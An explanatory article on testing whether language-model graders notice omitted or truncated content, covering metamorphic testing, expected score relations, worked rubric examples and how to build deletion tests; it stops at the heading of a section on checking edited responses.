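# Testing whether language-model graders notice incomplete and truncated answers

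## Language-model graders and the idea of testing them by deletion

A language-model grader is a large language model that rates the quality of an output, usually one written by another model. Researchers also call it a judge, an evaluator or an autograder. A deletion test is one way to check whether its ratings are reliable. The tester removes some sentences from an answer or cuts off the end, has the grader score the original and the shortened version, and sees whether the score changed as it should have.

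Language-model graders have spread because human grading is slow and expensive. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of setting up a grader on four benchmarks that experts had already graded. In several cases the simplest setup matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that graders now assign benchmark scores, select training data, supply the reward signal when developers train a model further, and help decide which models and prompts are deployed. If a grader overlooks missing content, a model trained on its scores is not penalised for leaving things out.

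### What a grader receives and returns

A grader's prompt contains instructions, the user's question and the answer to grade. A typical template, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), has the grader reason step by step and then give a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), general-purpose graders usually get the question and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer, while graders that check an answer against documents also get the documents.

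A grader can miss an error if it isn't given the information needed to detect it. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a homeowner's question was how much it typically costs to build another storey onto a house. The system found three passages but replied that they did not settle the matter. The reply was fluent and suitably cautious, and a grader that received only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When given the passages as well, the grader flagged the reply and cited a passage with a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

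Language-model graders are commonly set up in four ways. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described three of these in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and noted that testers can combine them.

In the simplest setup, the grader scores one response on a fixed scale. This takes little compute and needs only the response, but the grader may miss a small difference between two answers, and the scores can shift when a different model does the grading.

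A grader can also compare two responses to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (10 systems make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950). The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two similar answers, GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. To correct for this, they ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

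A tester can also give the grader a reference answer to compare against. On ten mathematics questions, each run with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) notes that a reference also gives the grader a target for coverage, because it contains the points a full answer would include.

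The last set-up uses a rubric, a list of criteria. In the version that Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied, the grader gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the score is the share that the response satisfies. If the criteria carry weights, the score becomes

score = (sum of the weights of satisfied criteria) / (sum of all weights)

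so a response that meets criteria worth 5, 3 and 1 but misses one worth 3 gets 9/12, or 0.75. Splitting the judgement up like this makes it easier to inspect, though not always more accurate: Dev and colleagues found that breaking grading into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods.

Evaluations often combine these grading methods. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for instance, the grader marks a single student's solution using both a rubric and a reference answer, and missing intermediate steps matter a good deal in this task.

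### Omission, truncation and commission error

Suppose a user asks when a museum opens on weekdays and at weekends, and what a ticket costs. The original response, before any deletion, is "The museum opens at nine on weekdays and at ten at weekends. A ticket costs 12 euros."

An omission is content that the task required but the answer leaves out. For example, if the task asks for a museum's opening hours and ticket price, the answer "The museum opens at nine on weekdays. A ticket costs 12 euros" omits the weekend hours, though everything it says is true and it reads like a finished answer.

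A response is truncated when its end is missing, either because a tester cut it on purpose or because the system hit a limit on output length. For example, "The museum opens at nine on weekdays and at" is truncated.

A commission error is a false, altered or unsupported statement that is present in the response, such as "A ticket costs 15 euros."

Truncation and omission often coincide, but not always, since a response that loses its end usually loses something the user wanted. If the original response had ended with "Enjoy your visit!", cutting that line would truncate the response without omitting anything the task required. A cut that falls at the end of a sentence also leaves no visible sign of truncation. "The museum opens at nine on weekdays and at ten at weekends" looks complete unless the reader remembers the question about the ticket.

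Omissions and commission errors require different work from a grader. A grader can check a false price because it appears in the answer. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, study medical notes that AI systems draft from consultations. They observe that an omission leaves no text to point at. To find one, a grader has to work out what should have been there. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits of such notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

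### Why agreement with people is not enough

Researchers usually validate a grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Such results are a large part of the case for using graders, but they are averages over ordinary chatbot answers.

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 answers lack something important, and that a grader agrees with the human raters on 84% of the complete answers but gets every incomplete one wrong. Its overall agreement is 798 out of 1,000, or 79.8%, compared with 84% if it had graded the incomplete answers as well as the rest. A reader who saw only the 79.8% would be unlikely to guess that the grader misses omissions.

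Collecting more incomplete answers only partly solves the problem, because faults in ordinary outputs tend to occur together. A model that leaves out the weekend hours may also write clumsily. If the raters mark its answer down for the omission and the grader marks it down for the prose, their scores will agree, but this agreement doesn't show how the grader would treat a well-written answer with the same omission.

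A tester can isolate what affects a grader's score by making one change to an answer, leaving the rest alone, and comparing the scores before and after. Apart from the grader's random variation between runs, any difference must come from the change. Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, but they added text instead of deleting it. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each judged the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. These models are now obsolete, but an agreement rate alone would not have exposed the weakness in any of them.

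Papers in this area often call the altered texts "adversarial", which here means that someone designed them to find failures, not that an adversary is necessarily involved.

### Where the method comes from

The idea of comparing two runs, instead of checking one run against the truth, comes from software engineering. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, noted that for many programs the tester has no feasible way of knowing the right output. Their example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. If it returns a distance of 34, confirming that no shorter path exists is very hard unless the network is small. But if every link runs both ways, the distance must be the same in both directions, so the tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. If the second run returns anything other than 34, the tester knows the program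 has a bug without knowing the true distance. The tester can also pick a stop along the returned path and run the program on each of the two legs, whose lengths should add up to 34.

Such a test proves that something is wrong if the relation is broken, but passing it is only weak evidence that the program is correct, because the program may have made the same mistake twice.

Grading has the same difficulty. There is often no fact of the matter about whether an essay deserves a 7 or an 8, but most people would accept that it deserves less once its main argument is removed. If f(x) is the score of the original response and f(x′) the score of the damaged one, the tester can check whether f(x′) < f(x) without knowing what either score should be. The expected relation is a rule like this one, which states in advance how the score should change. Not every deletion should lower the score, so the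 choice of rule needs its own justification. Here too, satisfying the relation does not show that the scores are right. A grader that gave every original response a 3 and every damaged one a 2 would satisfy it, but would score excellent answers too low.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the method to language software and called it CheckList. They argued that accuracy on held-out data, which is set aside from training, often overstates how well a model works because that data shares the biases of the training data. CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. For example, a program that labels the sentiment of a sentence should not call "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" negative. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the name of a city in a tweet to an airline,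 and expects the same output. A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to such a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

Some well-regarded systems did badly on these tests. A version of the language model BERT that scored 92.7% on its sentiment benchmark failed on 84.8% of sentences built like the one about the plane. Google's commercial sentiment service rated tweets as noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases after a negative phrase was added. Invariance and directional tests need no human labels, so they are easy to run in bulk. A deletion test is usually a directional expectation test with a grader in place of the sentiment model. It pairs well with an invariance control, a harmless change that should not affect the score, which can reveal a grader that marks down every altered text.

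Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, then applied the approach to the predecessors of today's graders: automatic metrics, which are formulas or small trained models that score machine-written text. They tested 25 metrics with 34 templates for altering text, covering 18 quality criteria across six tasks such as translation, summarisation and image captioning. Several templates delete words. One turns "A small boy playing with a red ball" into "A small playing with a red", and another cuts the sentence off after "with a". A different template changes a cricketer's birth year from 1990 to 1950, which leaves the length the same. Others make harmless changes, such as writing "two" for "2", that should not lower the score.

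To decide how far a score ought to fall, Sai and colleagues asked 15 annotators to rate the damage from each template between 0 and 10. They then measured how far each metric departed from the human view:

s = (h(p′) − h(p)) − (f(p′) − f(p))

Here p is the original text, p′ is the altered text, and h and f are the human and metric scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If a deletion lowers the human score by 0.60 and the metric's score from 0.90 to 0.85, then s = −0.60 − (−0.05) = −0.55. A value near zero means the metric's score changed about as much as the human score, and a large negative value means the metric's score barely changed.

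BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore were among the metrics that best tracked human ratings, but their scores changed far too little when a translation gained a negation or a wrong number. For texts written from structured data, most metrics failed to detect missing named entities, which often carry the most important information. This is direct evidence that a scorer can agree with people comparatively well and still miss damage that any reader would see. It is weaker evidence about graders that agree with people 80% of the time, because the metrics' agreement with people was modest. Of the 271 correlations with human scores, 228 were below 0.3.

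The method also depends on the alteration changing the text only in the way the tester intended. In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022) tried existing techniques for generating adversarial texts automatically. They judged them unsuitable for finding the limits of good metrics because the techniques did not preserve meaning. If the meaning has changed, a changed score may be correct. Deletion can also change meaning. A stock example in this literature shortens "I was being followed" to "I followed", which only removes words but creates a new and false claim. A grader that marks it down may therefore have detected an error of commission rather than an omission.

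Some tools now apply this method specifically to language-model graders. One of them, SANE, derives its tests from a description of what the grader is supposed to measure. Ludwick and Hsiao built it that way because the same change should sometimes raise one score and lower another. For example, adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision, but it should raise a score for coverage if the detail supplies something important that was missing.

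## What a correct grader should do when text is missing

Before running a deletion test, the tester has to decide what a correct grader would do with the shortened response. The usual expectation is that the score should fall, and the argument for it has three premises:

- The deletion removed content from the response.
- That content mattered to the task.
- The criterion that the grader applies depends on that content.

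The score should fall when all three conditions are true. If any of them is false, a grader that leaves the score unchanged may be right, but the test will count it as wrong. This can happen with ordinary answers.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn on a finger, and a model replies in six sentences. A rubric awards up to 15 points for five pieces of advice.

| | Sentence | Points for its content | Correct score without this sentence |
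|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Sorry to hear about your burn. | 0 | 15 |
| S2 | Hold the finger under cool running water for 20 minutes. | 5 | 15 |
| S3 | Take off any rings before the finger swells. | 2 | 13 |
| S4 | Don't put ice on the burn, and cover it loosely with cling film. | 2 + 2 | 11 |
| S5 | The main thing is to hold the finger under cool running water for 20 minutes. | the same 5 as S2 | 15 |
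| S6 | See a doctor if the burn is larger than a coin or blisters badly. | 4 | 11 |

Deleting the courtesy should not change the score because it earns no points. Deleting either of the two cooling sentences should not change it either, because the other one remains. A perfect grader therefore lowers the score in only three of the six cases. If the tester expects a lower score every time, the perfect grader has a detection rate of 50%, while a grader that ignores the content and marks down any shorter answer gets 100%. If the tester instead sets the correct expectation for each deletion, the perfect grader gets all six cases right and the length-based grader gets three.

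The points lost for separate deletions don't simply add up either. Deleting S2 or S5 alone should leave the score unchanged, but deleting both should lower it by 5 points. Of the 15 ways to delete two of the six sentences, 13 should lower the score. The other two delete the courtesy and one of the cooling sentences. So with larger deletions the tester can more safely expect a lower score, but learns less about which omission the grader noticed.

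### Where the argument breaks

Removing text does not always remove content, as S5 shows. This also applies to questions. In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), researchers deleted parts of the context from 53 linguistic puzzles and had a language model judge whether each puzzle was still solvable. Some were, because the deleted example was redundant. Similarly, a tester can ask whether a reader of a cut answer could still do everything the task required.

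That question is harder when the remaining text only implies what the tester cut. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, give the example of a user who asks how many planets the solar system has. One response names the planets but leaves out the number eight. Wanner and colleagues treat the key information as missing, and a user who wanted a number would probably agree. But the user could get the number by counting the names, so the tester must decide whether the grader should give credit for an implied answer. Fox and colleagues met a similar difficulty in their clinical notes, where a strong mention of a missing fact sometimes survived elsewhere in the note. They reported these cases separately, as an open problem.

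Even an exact repetition may not fully replace the missing text. Without S2, the burn answer gives the cooling advice only after telling the user to cover the burn, so a user who followed the sentences in order would do the steps in the wrong order. The 15-point rubric has no criterion for order, so the correct score is still 15, but it should be lower under a rubric that has one.

A deletion can also create an error of commission, as when "I was being followed" becomes "I followed". In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) study scientific claims that go further than their evidence. Two of their edits only delete text. One removes a hedge, and the other removes the conditions under which researchers observed an effect. In the burn answer, cutting S6 down to "See a doctor" creates the same kind of error, because the advice then applies to everyone with a minor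 burn.

The premise that the content mattered has an obvious exception in the courtesy. A better counterexample is content that is true, relevant and welcome, but that the task doesn't require. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, evaluated systems that search a collection of documents and write an answer from them. For each question they had a list of facts, which this literature calls nuggets. A "vital" fact must be in a good answer, whereas an "okay" fact is worth having but not essential. They computed two scores:

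All Strict = (facts fully present) / (all facts)

Vital Strict = (vital facts fully present) / (all vital facts)

One of Pradeep and colleagues' questions was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Their list of facts labeled the sale of captives to Europeans "vital" and the growth of slavery within Africa "okay". If an answer contains all the facts on a list of four vital facts and one okay fact, deleting the okay fact from the answer lowers All Strict from 5/5 to 4/5 but leaves Vital Strict at 4/4. They used Vital Strict as their main score, so by their standard the score should not change after this deletion.

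The share of facts labeled vital also depends on whether people or an automatic method list and label them. For 20 questions, human assessors wrote the lists of facts and labeled 59.0% of the facts vital. For the same questions, the automatic method produced its own lists and labeled 70.3% vital. A tester who relied on the automatic labels would expect the score to fall more often than one who relied on the human labels.

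The last premise, that the criterion depends on the content, fails when the grader scores only whether the statements in an answer are true. Wanner and colleagues collected answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model remove from each answer the information most important for answering the question. For open-ended questions, the sources supported 83.62% of claims before the deletion and 83.58% after, even though the average answer shrank from 29 claims to 20. The nearly unchanged score is correct for what it measures, because the remaining claims were about as likely to be true as before. The share of expected facts that the answers contained, which was measured separately, fell from 24.35% to 18.61%.

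Even if all three premises are true, the scale may be too coarse for the score to change. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) includes a five-level scale for completeness. An answer gets 5 if it covers every aspect of the question, 4 if it lacks minor aspects and 3 if it lacks key ones. Suppose the ring advice and the ice warning in the burn answer are both minor. Removing one should lower the score from 5 to 4, and removing the other as well should leave it at 4. A tester who started with the ring advice already missing and then removed the ice warning would see no change, and might wrongly conclude that the grader had failed to notice the removal.

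Chen and colleagues avoid many of these mistakes by classifying each edit by its effect on the correct verdict rather than its size. Changing two words in a quantifier can make a claim false, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave the verdict unchanged. They also had human annotators decide which way each verdict should move, and required agreement of at least 0.75. If a model decided instead, the experiment would be testing one model's judgement against another's. For the same reason, Ludwick and Hsiao check that the expected relation applies to each generated case, among other validity conditions.

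### Four expected relations

Once the tester knows what the deleted text was worth, the expectation can take one of four forms. In the formulas, f(x) and f(x′) are again the scores before and after the deletion. The tolerance ε allows for noise, the variation in a grader's scores when it grades the same text more than once.

**No change.** The score should stay within the tolerance:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

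This test suits cases where only the courtesy or one sentence about cooling is deleted. It assumes that the deleted text was worth nothing under the criterion. As Chen and colleagues point out, a grader that gives every response the same score always passes, so passing this test alone is no evidence that the grader reads the answer.

**A fall beyond the noise.** The score should drop by more than the tolerance:

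f(x′) < f(x) − ε

This assumes that the lost content was worth more than ε and that the original score was high enough to fall that far. If a grader's scores on the burn answer vary by 2 points between runs, deleting the ring sentence is too small a change to test with this relation, because the correct score without it is 13 and the relation requires a score below 13.

Ludwick and Hsiao use a weaker requirement in one of their tests. When they add toxic language to a text, the toxicity score doesn't have to rise, but it must not fall by more than ε. The equivalent for a harmful deletion is f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε. With a tolerance of 0.5, a grader that gives 8 to both the original and the damaged response passes this weaker test, which allows the damaged response to score up to 8.5, but fails the stricter one, which requires it to score below 7.5. A report that a grader "passed" is hard to interpret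 unless it states which version the tester used.

**A fall that never reverses.** The tester makes a series of cuts, each removing everything the previous one did and something more. If x₀ is the original and x₁ to x_K are the shortened versions, then

f(x₀) ≥ f(x₁) ≥ … ≥ f(x_K), with f(x₀) > f(x_K)

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied a rule of this kind to older automatic metrics. They expected a text missing its last 20% to rank below the same text missing its last 10%, because it had lost more information.

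That is reasonable on average, but not for every text. If the tester removes sentences from the burn answer one at a time, starting at the end, the correct scores are 15, 11, 11, 7, 5 and 0. The score stays at 11 when the tester removes the repeated cooling advice. A perfect grader would therefore satisfy the formula above but fail a test that required the score to fall at every step. The formula also assumes that none of the deleted text was harmful. If S6 had been advice to put butter on the burn, removing it should have raised the score.

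Noise makes this relation harder to test. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, propose a similar hypothesis for language models used as judges and labellers. As researchers corrupt the input more heavily, expected accuracy should never rise, and it should fall at least once. In practice, they fit a straight line to the results and check whether its slope is significantly below zero. They acknowledge that a negative slope does not rule out reversals. For example, the scores 9, 7, 8, 4 and 3 fall by 1.5 points per step on average, and the slope is statistically significant at the 5% level, even though the score rose between the second and third versions. This grader would pass a slope test, so a tester who cares about reversals has to check each step, with enough repeated scores to tell a reversal from noise.

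**A fall proportional to the value lost.** If V(x) is the value of a response, the drop in the score should be

f(x) − f(x′) = λ × (V(x) − V(x′))

where λ converts units of value into units of the grader's scale. If a grader scores the burn answer out of 10 while the rubric has 15 points, λ is 10/15. Losing the advice about seeing a doctor should then cost about 2.7 points, and losing the ring advice about 1.3.

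Unlike the other three, this relation can expose a grader that notices every omission but treats them all alike. It also assumes the most, because someone has to supply the right weights and a point has to mean the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Sai and colleagues took the weights from their annotators' damage ratings. Wanner and colleagues tried giving each claim more weight than the next on a ranked list, but thought this assumption was too strong for most cases. They left open where the weights should come from.

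The tester must also compute V from whatever remains in the response, and can't just subtract a fixed value for each deleted sentence. Rubric designers often try to make their criteria independent. *GIM* (2026), for instance, has each rubric item test one aspect, with a score that doesn't depend on the other items. The burn rubric meets that standard, but its sentences are not independent, because two of them earn the same 5 points. Ludwick and Hsiao include subadditivity among the general requirements from which they derive tests. In its usual mathematical sense, this means that two pieces of text together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values:

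V(A and B) ≤ V(A) + V(B)

The two cooling sentences satisfy this, since 5 ≤ 5 + 5. The inequality reverses for the losses, because deleting both sentences loses 5, more than the 0 + 0 lost by deleting each one alone.

Some marking schemes are deliberately not proportional. The 0-to-7 scheme in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) combines checkpoints that earn points, deductions, and items that earn no credit, so a long passage may be worth nothing and a short one may decide most of the mark. Pradeep and colleagues' strict scores are not proportional either. They give no credit for a fact that is only partly present, so cutting half of a vital fact lowers the score as much as cutting all of it.

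### The same deletion under different criteria

Completeness, faithfulness and concision can react differently to the same deletion, and the formulas in *FineSurE* (2024), a method for grading summaries, show why:

completeness = (key facts that the summary contains) / (all key facts)

faithfulness = (sentences without factual errors) / (all sentences)

conciseness = (sentences that convey a key fact) / (all sentences)

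The burn answer has five key facts, one for each piece of advice. Suppose also that the ring sentence gives a false reason for its advice, so that five of the six sentences are free of errors. The correct scores are then:

| Sentence deleted | Completeness | Faithfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| S1, the courtesy | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| S3, the rings | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
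| S5, the repeated cooling advice | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| S6, when to see a doctor | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Completeness can only fall or stay level when text is deleted, because the number of key facts in the denominator is fixed. Faithfulness is the share of the remaining sentences that are correct. If the answer contains one error, faithfulness rises when the deletion removes it and falls slightly when the deletion removes a correct sentence, because the error then makes up more of the answer. If the answer has no errors, faithfulness stays at 1.00 whatever the tester deletes. An older metric's precision score rose for a related reason when He and colleagues cut more from the end of a text.

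Deleting the courtesy raises the conciseness score, as one would expect, but deleting the repeated sentence, S5, lowers it. The formula counts S5 as a sentence that conveys a key fact, even though most readers would say that removing it made the answer more concise. A tester therefore has to work from the definition the grader received, not from the name of the criterion. The tests in *BabelJudge* (2026) pad responses with repeated sentences and treat the result as strictly worse. By that standard, deleting S5 should raise an overall quality score, although it leaves the 15-point score unchanged.

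*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) arranges 11 criteria in a hierarchy and specifies which ones each kind of edit should affect. Deleting a sentence should lower informativeness and the broader criteria that include it, such as overall quality, but not fluency or grammar. In one example, a summary says that Josh wants to buy a tablet, has heard from Brian that other brands beat Apple, and will call Brian after work. Removing the sentence about the call makes the summary less informative but leaves it fluent.

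They also asked 40 annotators whether the edits had the expected effects. With the most detailed definitions of the criteria, the annotators' judgements matched the expectations 94.4% of the time. This supports the lists well, but even a carefully chosen expectation can be wrong, as the remaining 5.6% of judgements suggest. The graders did less well. After a sentence deletion, GPT-3.5 lowered its informativeness score by 0.11 on average and its fluency score by 0.05. Both changes were small, so its main failing was barely reacting to the deletion rather than confusing the two criteria.

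### Scoring the text or the ability of the model

People use a grader's scores to judge both a piece of text and the model that wrote it. These uses conflict in a deletion test, because the tester's cut damages the response without changing the model's ability. A grader that measured ability perfectly would give the original and the damaged response the same score, and so fail the test. Deletion tests therefore make sense only if the grader's job is to score the text it is given. In ordinary grading, several kinds of missing text make it harder to decide whether to score the text or the model.

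An answer can still be sufficient after a cut. If a user asks who wrote *The Great Gatsby* and the first sentence names F. Scott Fitzgerald, the rest of the paragraph is background the user didn't ask for. In Wanner and colleagues' data, the automatic labels marked only about 4.3 of the 22.4 claims in an average answer to a factual question as vital, compared with 11.3 of 29.0 for open-ended questions. A random deletion from an answer to a factual question will therefore usually miss the part that matters, and a correct grader should often leave the completeness score unchanged. However, Wanner and colleagues' prompts asked for a paragraph, so cutting the answer to a single sentence would break that instruction even if the name survived. A grader that scored instruction-following could reasonably lower the score.

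It is hard to decide how much a missing safety warning should lower the score. Without S6, the burn answer still earns 11 out of 15, or 73%, which would pass many thresholds. But if the user has a serious burn, the missing sentence may be the most important one. Fox and colleagues flag a clinical note if it lacks even one critical fact, however good the rest is. A reviewer they consulted agreed with this rule but added that five missing facts would be far worse than one, and they concluded that the number of missing facts should appear beside the flag.

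The count is useful because a flag can't show further losses once it is raised. Wanner and colleagues flagged any response that lacked at least one vital fact. For open-ended questions, they flagged 87.2% of the original responses, and deleting key information raised that share only to 91.2%. A tester who looked only at whether the flag changed would learn very little from those responses.

The grader should score the text here too. A user who gets no warning about when a burn needs a doctor is in the same danger whether the model lacked that information or had it and left it out. A developer trying to fix the problem would want to know which happened, but can't tell from one response.

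A proof without its last step is harder to grade, because mathematicians often leave routine steps to the reader. Graders have been given quite different instructions for this case. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) counts a proof as incomplete if it omits computations that need a lot of algebra, even if it outlines the method. *QED-Nano* (2026) lists the same omission among minor mistakes, for which the grader usually deducts one or two points. So if a tester deletes a long final calculation, the grader should change its verdict under the first set of instructions but make only a small deduction under the second. Neither is wrong, but the tester has to know which one the grader is following.

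*Not All Proofs Are Equal* also instructs the grader to assume that a model doesn't know how to derive any step it skips or calls trivial, since the model was told not to do either. This is a sensible way to stop a model from bluffing past a gap. In a deletion test the assumption is false, because the model did write the missing step, but this does no harm as long as the grader uses the assumption only to decide what credit the remaining text has earned.

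The deduction should also depend on where the missing step was. If the last step of a proof is deleted, the grader should deduct only the credit for that step and its conclusion, because no other step depends on it. A missing step in the middle can affect more of the proof, since later steps may depend on it, but a grader can penalize this too heavily. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that sometimes treated a long chain of later steps as unproven because a trivial step was missing, although human graders would have given high partial credit. Such a grader would do very well on a test that only checked whether the score fell.

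A missing step may also be unnecessary. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) has graders accept a different valid method by matching its steps to equivalent points in the marking scheme, and it warns against automatically penalizing a proof that omits a step listed in the rubric. If a tester deletes the final step of one argument but the response contains a second, complete argument, the correct score may not change.

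The choice between grading the text and grading the model's ability matters most when the evaluator's own length limit has cut off the answer. Suppose the burn answer ends after the cling film advice. The model may have chosen to stop there, it may have run past a limit it knew about, or the evaluator's software may have cut the response at a limit the model didn't know about. The text is identical in all three cases and equally useful to the person with the burn, so the grader should give it 11 points each time.

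The evaluator's conclusion about the model should depend on whether the limit was part of the task. If it was, running past it is a failure by the model. In Pradeep and colleagues' evaluation, for example, the task set a maximum of 400 words, so the systems had to fit the important facts into that space. If the limit was a hidden setting, the 4 lost points result from the evaluator's choice, and averaging them into the model's results would make the model look less capable than it is.

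It is better to have the grader score the text that is there than to tell it about the cut so that it can make allowances. To make allowances, the grader would have to guess what the model would have written next, and two models that produced the same text could get different scores. Recording the cause of the cut separately lets the evaluator decide, under a stated policy, whether to rerun the response, exclude it or count it as it stands.

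## How a deletion test is built and scored

After deciding how a correct grader should react, a tester builds and scores the test in six steps: choose the original responses, choose what to delete, decide how much to delete, check each edited response, run the grader and compute a result.

### Choosing the original responses

The original response should be complete, so that the deletion is the only known fault in the shortened version. For *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with mathematical solutions in which people had already labelled each step. They kept only the 450 solutions that had at least five steps and whose every step the annotators had judged correct and useful.

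Texts written by experts don't always meet this standard. When Fox and colleagues compared 53 clinicians' reference notes with the consultations they described, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7. More than half of the discrepancies, counting minor ones, were missing facts. Fox and colleagues therefore repaired the notes before deleting anything. If a tester skips this repair and the grader has already marked a note down for its original omissions, deleting another fact may not change the score.

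The original response must also have a score that can fall. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader-auditing tool that damages a response only if it passed on a pass-or-fail scale or scored above the minimum on a numerical scale.

Another option is to generate originals that are correct by construction. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a script that simulates a customer-support agent and always follows the procedure. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, and the grader reads the record of those actions and their results. The script removes the need for human labels but is somewhat less realistic. When a language model did the same job 60 times, none of its replies matched the script's.

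### Choosing what to delete

| What the tester deletes | What the test can reveal | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | Whether scores fall on average when text is lost | Many deletions remove nothing of value |
| The final fraction | Whether the grader notices an answer that stops early | The end may hold the conclusion or only a courtesy |
| Names and other entities | Whether the grader expects specifics | The sentences left behind may be ungrammatical |
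| A chosen key fact | Whether the grader notices the loss of required content | The fact may survive elsewhere in the response |
| Every trace of a fact | Whether the grader notices a fact that is certainly absent | Repetitive texts are hard to clean |
| One step in an agent's record | Whether the grader checks the procedure as well as the outcome | Later steps may still depend on the missing one |
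| The second half of that record | Whether the grader checks that the agent finished | The final reply usually goes too, which makes the loss obvious |

Random deletion takes the least work because nobody has to understand the text. But as the burn answer showed, half of the single-sentence deletions from a response may deserve no penalty. Mittal and Arike deleted random steps only between roughly 30% and 90% of the way through each solution, so that a grader couldn't succeed by checking just the beginning and the end.

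Deleting the final fraction of an answer comes closest to what a length limit does. *BabelJudge* does this by removing whole sentences, so no half-finished sentence reveals the cut. Another operator removes capitalised and other name-like words. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" might become "was born in in 1867", which a grader could mark down for its grammar without noticing that the name and place are missing. The operator also can't use capital letters to find names in Hindi and Arabic, two of the four languages *BabelJudge* covers, because their scripts have none.

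Removing a particular fact usually requires a language model, because the surrounding sentence has to be rewritten. MAWILE includes both a rule-based and a model-written deletion. "Partial completion" uses a fixed rule to remove the last separable part of a response. For "requirement omission", a language model removes or weakens content that satisfies one of the task's requirements. If the model weakens "see a doctor" to "consider seeing a doctor", the advice is still present, so a grader that objects has not necessarily noticed an omission.

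Removing every trace of a fact is harder still. In Fox and colleagues' repaired notes, 32% of all facts and 51.6% of the facts they graded critical appeared in more than one place. Of their 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, only 71 passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still present in some form or because the note no longer read naturally. Deletions that deliberately left a trace passed more often (114 of 151). A test built only from complete removals therefore overrepresents facts mentioned only once, which are often not the most important ones.

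*AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer questions about videos, tests whether a grader notices that the evidence for one milestone is missing. It deletes from the agent's record the actions that obtained the evidence, the resulting observations and every later mention of them.

Deleting one step from a record, as *BabelJudge* does, can leave it unclear what happened. If a refund appears without an eligibility check before it, the agent may have skipped the check, or the log may have lost a line. Mohammadi avoids this ambiguity by removing the check from the agent's list of actions and running the edited list again, so every result in the record comes from a run without the check.

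*BabelJudge* cuts a record at its midpoint and removes the second half. Mohammadi instead stops the agent before it acts and replaces its final reply with a holding message. Early stops can be harder to detect when they are not artificially created. A grader told to check every step flagged 44 of 50 artificial early stops, but only 6 of the 13 that occurred when a language model played the agent. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a resolution, which never happened in the artificial cases.

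### Setting the amount

*BabelJudge* deletes at two severities, 0.3 and 0.6. For truncation, it removes the last 30% or 60% of the sentences. In a six-sentence answer that is 1.8 or 3.6 sentences, so the software has to round. In a two-sentence answer, rounding can make the real fraction far from the stated one.

The stated fraction may also refer to only part of the response. Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps, rounding up. A solution of median length has 13 steps, eight of which count as middle steps, so the four levels remove 1, 3, 4 and 6 steps. The "70%" deletion thus removes 46% of that solution.

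They also drew a new random sample of steps at each deletion level, so the 30% version of a solution can keep a crucial step that the 10% version lost. A correct grader would then score the more heavily cut version higher. This has little effect on an average over 450 solutions, but to check a single response for reversals, each cut has to include everything the smaller cut removed.

Random variation in a grader's scores can hide the drop caused by a small deletion. Large deletions are easier to notice, but they also make the answer much shorter, so a grader that simply prefers long answers will pass unless the tester adds a length-matched control.

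### Checking the edited responses

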